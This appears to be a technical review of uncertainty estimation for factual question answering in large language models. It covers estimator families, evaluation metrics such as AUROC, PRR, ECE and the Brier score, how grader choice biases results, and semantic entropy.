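# Uncertainty Estimation for Factual Question Answering in Large Language Models, and Its Use as a Signal of Robustness

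## Uncertainty, distribution shift and three senses of robustness

Uncertainty estimation for large language models gives each answer an uncertainty score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The same information with the scale reversed is called confidence. Most of the research concerns closed-book question answering, in which a model answers short factual questions from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine.

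Uncertainty estimates are usually used to filter answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the model drafts an answer and a second step computes a confidence score for it. The system shows the draft if the score reaches a threshold and "I do not know" if it doesn't. Whoever builds the system chooses the score and the threshold using a set of test questions. Distribution shift is a difference between those questions and the ones the system receives in use.

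### From question to answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the question and the tokens written so far. Xia and colleagues write this as $p_i = \mathrm{Softmax}(f(x, r_{<i}))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $f$ is the network, which returns one raw number per token. Softmax turns these raw numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token to add to the answer, and the process repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

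Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can differ. How much they differ depends on a setting called temperature, $t$. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) divides each token's log-probability by $t$ before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. If three candidates for the first token have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at $t=1$ uses those values unchanged. At $t=0.5$ they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $t=2$ roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $t$ approaches 0, the top candidate's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

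Users of many current models can't choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the parameter out, and the documentation for the Kimi K2.6 model lists it as fixed. Experiments that vary the temperature therefore need older models or models that the experimenter can run directly.

The generated text shows almost nothing about the probabilities behind it. In the example above, greedy decoding outputs the first candidate at a probability of 0.6, and it would output the same word at 0.99 or 0.35. Models also don't reliably decline to answer when they don't know. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 539 single-answer factual questions. The models got between 31% and 35% of the questions wrong, and none declined to answer without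 being prompted to.

Uncertainty estimators need evidence beyond an answer's wording to judge whether the model knew the answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 estimators into four families by the source of that evidence. Probability-based estimators use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Consistency-based estimators sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Self-checking estimators ask the model whether its answer is right, or how sure it is. Internal-state estimators use the network's activations, often through a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict correctness. These divisions are partly a matter of convention. For example, Xia and colleagues put methods that group sampled answers by meaning in a separate family, while Bakman and colleagues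 classify them as probability-based.

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trace uncertainty estimation to earlier work on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Two of the standard methods for classifiers are Monte Carlo dropout (2016), which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and deep ensembles (2017), which compare several networks. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested such methods under distribution shift and found that confidence became less reliable as the data moved away from the training set. Work on generated text grew rapidly from about 2021 and needed new estimators, because free-text answers don't come from a fixed list and the model computes a new probability distribution at every token. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026)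 explains that differences in wording also complicate the estimates. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability between them, so each can look uncertain even when nearly all the probability is on answers that name Paris.

### Scores that rank and scores that are probabilities

Bakman and colleagues define a good uncertainty score only by how it ranks answers, with right answers scoring lower than wrong ones. Doubling every score would not change the ranking. A ranking is enough for an editor who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a fact-checker, but someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a score that accurately gives the probability that it is right. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, for example, acting is worthwhile only when that probability is above 90%.

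A score can rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. *Shared Doubt* (2026) compares several scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on the multilingual question set MKQA. In one of the comparisons, the probability of the whole answer ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 80% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.80), but it was off by 62 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.62). A probe ranked 82% of pairs correctly and was off by 12 points. The two scores are nearly interchangeable for the editor, but the whole-answer probability is close to useless to a person acting on one answer until somebody rescales it.

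### Missing knowledge, and questions with several answers

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data or consulting a reference work can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where more data cannot improve on a forecast of 50%. In factual question answering, aleatoric uncertainty commonly arises because a question has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, where the only answer is insulin, with asking for a medication for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs are all correct.

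They make the distinction exact. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution, with different wordings of one answer merged. Then

$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how widely the true answers spread. The divergence $KL(p^*\|p)$ measures how far the model's distribution lies from the true one, and is zero when they match. If a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the entropy is zero and the divergence reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. In that case, a model that spreads its probability over many answers can't have put much on the right one, so a wide spread is a dependable sign of ignorance.

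That inference fails when a question has several right answers. One question in their data asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and counts from a text corpus put the true distribution at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that gives each of these a probability of one third is almost exactly right. But a model that gives one third each to insulin, cortisol and dopamine when asked which hormone a type 1 diabetic lacks has put two thirds of its probability on wrong answers. Any score that depends only on the shape of the distribution is the same in both cases.

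The general proof starts with any distribution $p$ that a model assigns over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $p$, epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$, because $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$. Since $p$ is the same in both cases, it cannot be used to tell them apart. When Tomov and colleagues ran existing estimators on questions with several right answers, performance fell close to chance.

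How much this matters depends on how common ambiguous questions are. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that its factual benchmarks have clear-cut answers and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible, as does much of the field. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They report that about 16% of questions in TriviaQA, a standard set of quiz questions, are ambiguous, and cite a figure of over half for natural search queries. The error rate rose with the uncertainty score on clear questions but barely changed on ambiguous ones. Results on quiz questions therefore probably overstate how well the same scores would work on the questions people actually type.

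"Aleatoric" uncertainty also covers two situations that call for different behaviour. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, and a model can give either with full confidence. The answer to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could be "anagram" or "dyslexia", depending on what the user means, so the model should ask. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, it should search or abstain. A single score can't show which of these responses is appropriate, and Goloburda and colleagues found that the best type of estimator changed with the source of the uncertainty. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models, and this evidence supports that view.

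Estimators can also fail in the other direction. The 2026 conference paper *Position* argues that most current estimators measure a model's agreement with itself and miss errors that it makes consistently. For example, a model that has thoroughly but wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives Canberra almost no probability. Its epistemic uncertainty in the formula above is therefore very large, while every measure of spread is close to zero.

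### How questions change

The frequency of such confident errors depends on the questions. Tomov and colleagues prove a bound on it for questions with one right answer. Call a model "concentrated" when it puts at least 95% of its probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5%, which adds at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$ to the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer). With an average loss of 0.3, the model can therefore be concentrated on a wrong answer for at most 10% of all questions. If it is concentrated on half of the questions, at least four in five of those answers are right. If harder questions raise the average loss to 1.2, with the model and the score unchanged and the model still concentrated on half of the questions, the bound guarantees only that one in five of those answers is right. The true figure may be much better,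 but the bound then gives little reason to trust a concentrated answer.

Five kinds of shift matter for factual questions. One is a new subject, as when a clinic takes a threshold set on general trivia and applies it to questions about drug interactions. Another is rarer entities, as when a user asks for the birthplace of a provincial chemist instead of Marie Curie's. *CALIBER* (2026) reports results for the same 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a much harder set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 62.9% on TriviaQA and 5.1% on SimpleQA, and AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.592, not far above guessing. The two sets also differ in ways other than rarity, so rarity explains an unknown share of the drop.

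A question may ask about events that happened after the training data ends. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and its *Claude Fable 5* page gives a launch date of June 9, so at launch the model's training data already lacked the result of an election held in March 2026. The right answer can also change over time while the question's wording stays the same, as when a question asks who holds an office now.

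The phrasing can differ while the question stays the same. Bakman and colleagues introduced typos into questions and found that most estimators still performed well, but adding an instruction to answer with conviction and without hesitation worsened the performance of many of them. Finally, the task can differ, as when they set thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, and applied them to trivia questions.

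### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for three properties, and a model or a score can have one without the others.

Answer robustness means that a correct answer stays correct despite a disturbance, such as a higher temperature, a rewording or a misleading passage in the prompt. For each model and dataset, Fastowski and colleagues collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each question ten times at every temperature tested from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell for all five models, and some of the smaller ones lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The test starts from correct answers because a model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital might well give the same answer under every disturbance.

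Score robustness means that the score still separates right answers from wrong ones when the questions change. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, isolate it by keeping the test questions fixed and training the probe on data that differs from them more and more. On a scale where discarding answers at random gives 0 and discarding them perfectly gives 1, their best simple probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.63 on short answers after training on matching data and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The model's answers were the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the probe's score.

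Accuracy tracking means that changes in the model's overall accuracy can be detected from its scores on unlabelled questions. Good ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If every answer in a batch is scored 40% and 40% of them are right, the average score matches the accuracy, but the scores don't help find the errors. Scores can also rank answers correctly while all being far too high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence stops tracking accuracy reliably under shift, and that agreement-based scores can even rise while predictions are consistently wrong. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that correct for this usually assume that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. That assumption fails for facts that postdate the model's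 training.

*CALIBER* reports a calibration error of 0.276 on TriviaQA and 0.720 on SimpleQA. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 90% on TriviaQA and 77% on SimpleQA. An operator monitoring that average would have seen it fall by 13 points while accuracy fell by 58.

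## How an uncertainty score is checked against correct answers

The AUROC and calibration figures quoted so far all come from the same kind of test. An experimenter collects questions with reference answers, has the model answer them, grades each answer, and compares the grades with the uncertainty scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-examines earlier results on detecting false answers, uses a typical setup. Its questions include 3,610 real Google queries and 3,842 trivia questions. Two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answered each question once at temperature 0.1, and the experimenters graded that answer. Each model then answered each question ten more times at temperature 1.0, because some uncertainty scores are computed from repeated answers.

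For example, suppose five answers have confidences of 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (right) and 0.3 (wrong).

### Metrics for ranking

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid i \text{ right},\ j \text{ wrong})$$

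A tied pair counts as half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all but one, where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. An estimate from six pairs is very rough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) explains the usual way to get error bars, which is to resample the test set with replacement 1,000 times, recompute the AUROC each time and report the middle 95% of the results.

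The rejection-accuracy curve shows accuracy as the most uncertain answers are removed. With all five answers, accuracy is 0.60. It rises to 0.75 without the least confident answer, falls to 0.67 without the next, and is 1 when two answers remain and when one remains. The average of these values, 0.80, is the area under the curve. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that this area, unlike AUROC, depends directly on the model's overall accuracy. A random score would get 0.90 on a model that is right 90% of the time, so the metric can't fairly compare uncertainty scores across models.

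The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by placing the area between those for random and perfect discarding:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{AUC_{\text{unc}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}}$$

Random discarding leaves accuracy at 0.60 on average. Perfect discarding removes both wrong answers first, which gives an area of 0.87. The PRR is therefore (0.803 − 0.60)/(0.87 − 0.60), or 0.75. A negative PRR means the score does worse than random discarding.

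PRR also works with partial marks, whereas AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. If a grader returns a number between 0 and 1, researchers have to pick a cut-off before computing AUROC. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that they have picked it rather arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

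PRR also has variants. *ReDAct* (2026) stops the curve once half of the answers have been discarded, so that heavy discarding doesn't inflate the result. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) replaces each discarded answer with a correct one instead of dropping it. On the five answers above, these versions give about 0.39 and 0.67 instead of 0.75.

### Metrics for probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

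$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Across the five answers, mean confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.60. If the answers are split into two bins at 0.5, the four in the upper bin have a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, so their gap is zero. The remaining answer has a gap of 0.3, and the ECE is 0.06. But if every answer gets its own bin, the ECE is 0.34. With small test sets, the choice of bins can affect the ECE more than the uncertainty score does.

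The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The five answers have a Brier score of 0.16, and lower scores are better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones. If every answer had a confidence of 0.6, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, because 60% of the answers are right, but the Brier score would be 0.24.

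Halving all five confidences leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC and PRR stay the same. But mean confidence drops to 0.33 while accuracy is still 0.60, and the Brier score becomes worse than if every answer were given a confidence of 0.6.

| Metric | Practical question | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well does the score separate right answers from wrong ones? | 0.83 | 0.83 |
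| Area under the rejection-accuracy curve | How accurate are the answers that remain, averaged over all discard rates? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PRR | How much of the possible gain from discarding does the score achieve? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE (two bins) | Can a reader take "70% confident" at face value? | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | How good are the probabilities for decisions about single answers? | 0.16 | 0.26 |

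ECE and the Brier score only make sense for confidences between 0 and 1, but many uncertainty scores, such as entropies, have no such scale. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes rank-calibration error, which avoids this problem by comparing an answer's position in a ranking by confidence with its position in a ranking by expected correctness. According to the table of methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, researchers have used ranking alone to judge most methods that compare repeated answers.

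### Why a good ranking doesn't validate a threshold

Suppose an operator shows users only answers with confidence above 0.65. With the original confidences, users see three of the five answers, and two of those are right. With the halved confidences, they see none. AUROC and PRR are the same in both cases because they use only the order of the answers, while the threshold is applied to the confidence values themselves.

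The operator needs results at the threshold the system will use, measured on questions like the ones users will ask. In this example the system answers 60% of questions, 67% of its answers are right, and it gives a wrong answer to 20% of all questions. The last figure often matters most to the people affected by errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a metric based on it, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, but this metric also averages over thresholds. Bakman and colleagues test thresholds directly with average recall error, the gap between the share of errors a threshold should catch and the share it does catch.

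Averages can also hide the worst errors. *Position* argues that easy cases dominate AUROC. In a hypothetical set of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a score could give 40 of the wrong ones less confidence than any right answer and the other ten more than every right answer. Its AUROC would be a respectable 0.80, but the ten most confident answers would all be wrong. The paper proposes replacing AUROC with the share of errors that a score catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. That share would be 80% here, which also looks fine. The accuracy of the most confident tenth of answers would expose the problem, since it would be zero.

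### Who marks the answers

All of these metrics assume the grades are correct. For short factual answers, the strictest grader is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer. It rejects "The capital is Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score, F1, is their harmonic mean. Suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the reference is "Marie Curie". The correct answer "The 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded to Marie Curie" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/11, so its F1 is 0.31, lower than the 0.5 for the wrong answer "Pierre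 Curie".

Researchers have used cut-offs of both 0.3 and 0.5 for ROUGE-L. The full sentence about Marie Curie and "Pierre Curie" both pass at 0.3, but at 0.5 the full sentence fails and "Pierre Curie" scores exactly the cut-off. Liu and colleagues compared methods on a set of conversational questions and found that one consistency-based score could rank at the top or the bottom, depending only on the grader's cut-off.

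AlignScore uses a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Vashurin and colleagues give it the model's answer as the evidence and the reference as the claim, so that extra explanation in the answer doesn't lower the score. A general-purpose language model can also judge the answer when given the question and the reference. How it marks some borderline cases depends on its instructions. Goloburda and colleagues have their judge choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refused", and tell it to mark answers such as "X or Y" as incorrect. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as errors, so a model that often declines to answer would look less accurate.

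Researchers check other grading methods against human graders. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers. A prompted language model and AlignScore agreed most closely with these judgements. They told the annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, which makes grading consistent but carries over any mistake in the reference. For example, annotators would mark an up-to-date answer wrong if the reference named a minister who has since left office.

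*The Illusion of Progress* also found that a language-model judge agreed with human judgments much more closely than ROUGE-L did (0.72 against 0.14). But the 200 answers in this comparison were deliberately chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

### When the grader and the score share a bias

Random grading errors make every score look worse. If a test set has equally many right and wrong answers and the grader flips each grade with probability $p$, then according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*,

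$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With 15% of grades flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.64, so the better score still ranks higher. That error rate is realistic, since Liu and colleagues cite findings that automatic graders are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets. The AUROC falls further when the model is usually right. If 90% of answers are right, the more general formula that Santilli and colleagues derive reduces a true 0.80 to about 0.61, because most of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

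Grading errors that correlate with the uncertainty score are more dangerous because they can change which method ranks first. Answer length is the best-documented cause of this correlation. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. ROUGE-L F1 also penalises long answers. Suppose that in the five-answer example the right answer with confidence 0.6 is a full sentence, and ROUGE-L marks it wrong. This mistake raises AUROC from 0.83 to a perfect 1, because the three answers marked wrong now have the three lowest confidences.

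Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens, using eight uncertainty scores, seven graders, four datasets and four models. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, while reference answers in such datasets are often only a word or two. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under AlignScore and the language-model judge. Some of the apparent success of sequence probability in earlier work may therefore be due to the choice of grader.

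The choice of grading method can change AUROC substantially. *The Illusion of Progress* measured an AUROC of 0.852 for perplexity, a score based on average token probability, when ROUGE-L graded Mistral 7B's answers to the Google queries. With a language-model judge, it was 0.584. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%.) EigenScore, which compares the model's hidden states across repeated answers, fell from 0.873 to 0.669, and it correlated at 0.89 with answer length. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. In another experiment, repeating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

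The bias doesn't always make a score look better than it is. On trivia questions, perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B did better under the judge (0.789) than under ROUGE-L (0.733). Answer length can also be a real sign of error. In tests where the prompt included example answers, Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer, and average answer length reached an AUROC of 0.713 under the judge, close to 0.732 for semantic entropy and well above 0.635 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues asked for single-sentence answers, which may have removed much of that signal. This would explain why length did so badly in their tests. Any new uncertainty score should at least outperform answer length.

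Researchers can also cherry-pick the grader that most favours their method. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked how often each method would reach the top three under its most favourable grader. Perplexity did so in 44.4% of tests, compared with 12.5% under an average over several judges. The choice of grader can also change conclusions about distribution shift. The probe that Stacey and colleagues trained on a different task kept about half of its in-distribution PRR under AlignScore, but two thirds under a language-model judge (0.45, against 0.68 in-distribution).

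AUROC estimates based on a single language-model judge are still noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of judge could give an estimate a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95% confidence. This is about as large as many differences between competing methods. They recommend computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could influence both a judge's grades and a model's stated confidence, and they warn against using the same model to grade answers and compute the uncertainty score.

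Liu and colleagues avoid using a grader. They take multiple-choice questions, insert each option as if the model had written it, and compute a confidence for it. They then grade the options with the dataset's answer key and calculate AUROC and the other usual metrics from the confidences. However, the model might never have written those options itself. For much the same reason, Vashurin and colleagues object to earlier tests that scored one model's text with another model's probabilities. Results on supplied options are therefore best treated as a check on tests with the model's own answers.

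## Scores from token probabilities and from repeated answers

Scores from the token probabilities of a single answer take little extra compute, because the model calculates those probabilities anyway. Scores from repeated answers take more, because the model has to answer the same question several times. Neither kind requires training or questions with known answers.

### Scores from a single answer

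Suppose a model writes a three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$$

This is the maximum sequence probability (MSP), a confidence score. Its negative logarithm, 1.02 here, is an uncertainty score that ranks answers the same way. *LProp* (2026) lists it as "Sequence NLL" (negative log-likelihood).

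"Maximum" isn't quite accurate, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable answer. If the most probable first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the greedy answer has a probability of 0.30. Another answer might start with a token at 0.4, continue with one at 0.9, and reach 0.36. Finding the true maximum is impractical because each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by more than 100,000. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) therefore uses the greedy answer as an approximation and calls the resulting score G-NLL.

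MSP also penalises length: a 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.95 comes to 0.36 as well. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 for the three-token answer and 0.95 for the sentence. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, which is 1.41 and 1.05 respectively. Some papers use "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, which again gives the same ranking.

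Averaging also hides a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the sentence "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw" has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of the city, with 0.3. The product is 0.27, but the geometric mean is 0.88, well above the 0.71 of the three-token answer. If the model had answered with the city alone, both scores would have been 0.3. So asking for full sentences can nearly triple the normalised confidence even when the probability of the city's name stays the same.

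Mean token entropy uses more of the information available at each step. It is the entropy of the whole distribution over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. MSP and perplexity are the same in both cases. But mean token entropy is also an average, so a run of filler words predicted with high confidence can still mask uncertainty elsewhere in the answer.

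Weighted scores are meant to fix the dilution by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. In MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring), a small language model weights each token by how much that token contributes to the answer's meaning. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) weights both the tokens within an answer and whole answers within a group of samples. In a simplified example, suppose "Warsaw" gets 60% of the weight and the other nine tokens share the rest. The weighted geometric mean is then 0.48 instead of 0.88.

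Short answers contain little filler to remove. *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested MARS on TriviaQA with four small open-weight models, and its AUROC was within about two percentage points of perplexity's each time. Weighting should matter more for answers written as full sentences.

### From sampled wordings to sampled meanings

All of these scores depend on one particular wording, which may hold only part of the probability that the model gives to its meaning. Sampling several answers offers another way to estimate the model's uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers, and its usual estimate is the average negative log-probability of the $M$ sampled answers:

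$$H(Y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y^{(m)} \mid x)$$

This still counts different wordings as different answers.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread over meanings instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version, which has four steps.

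1. The model answers the same question several times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The check includes the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it does.
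3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added, and the totals are rescaled to sum to 1.
4. The score is the entropy of these totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th group. The discrete version replaces the probabilities in step 3 with counts, so a group's share is the fraction of samples in it.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, all in different wordings. The discrete semantic entropy is

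$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

If each of the ten wordings counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. It would still be 2.30 nats if all ten sentences named Canberra, but the semantic entropy would then be zero.

The two versions performed about equally well in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. One likely reason is that the standard version uses length-normalised probabilities, which often vary much less between answers than whole-answer probabilities do. A group's total therefore depends largely on how many answers it contains.

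The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it can be used with commercial models that don't return token probabilities. Outside users couldn't get GPT-4's token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but they could by the time the paper was published in June 2024. *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested DeepSeek-V3 through its commercial interface and included only seven of the sixteen scores, all computed from text alone. Access can differ between providers and between versions of a model, so developers need to check the documentation for the exact version they use. An interface that returns only the probability of each chosen token is enough for MSP and perplexity but not for mean token entropy.

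Semantic entropy can't rank questions on which all the samples agree, because they all get a score of zero. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, so a threshold chosen at one temperature doesn't carry over to another. If Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. A wide spread of answers is a sign of error only if the question has one right answer. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) notes that semantic entropy gives sensible results when the question tightly constrains what a plausible answer can mean.

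### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, Google queries and arithmetic word problems, for a total of 30 combinations of model and task. Each model gave one answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 graded against the reference. Each model also gave ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, which the researchers used to compute the scores.

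Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which uses length-normalised probabilities and doesn't group the answers by meaning, reached 0.691. P(True), which is based on asking the model whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

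The gap of 0.10 over naive entropy is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, at least when the answers are sentences. The models had to reply in a single brief but complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. Wording varies a lot in answers of that length, so the main test suited the method.

The experiment does not show whether sampling was necessary. Aichberger and colleagues point out that this and several other influential studies left out the simplest baseline, the probability of a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues write that length normalisation has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification, so the naive entropy in their comparison may not be the strongest score available from token probabilities.

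Semantic entropy is designed to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't catch errors that a model makes consistently. The AUROC figures count every kind of error, so they understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

### When grouping by meaning goes wrong

One of their examples shows how grouping can fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Some of the further samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation, while naive entropy correctly showed no problem.

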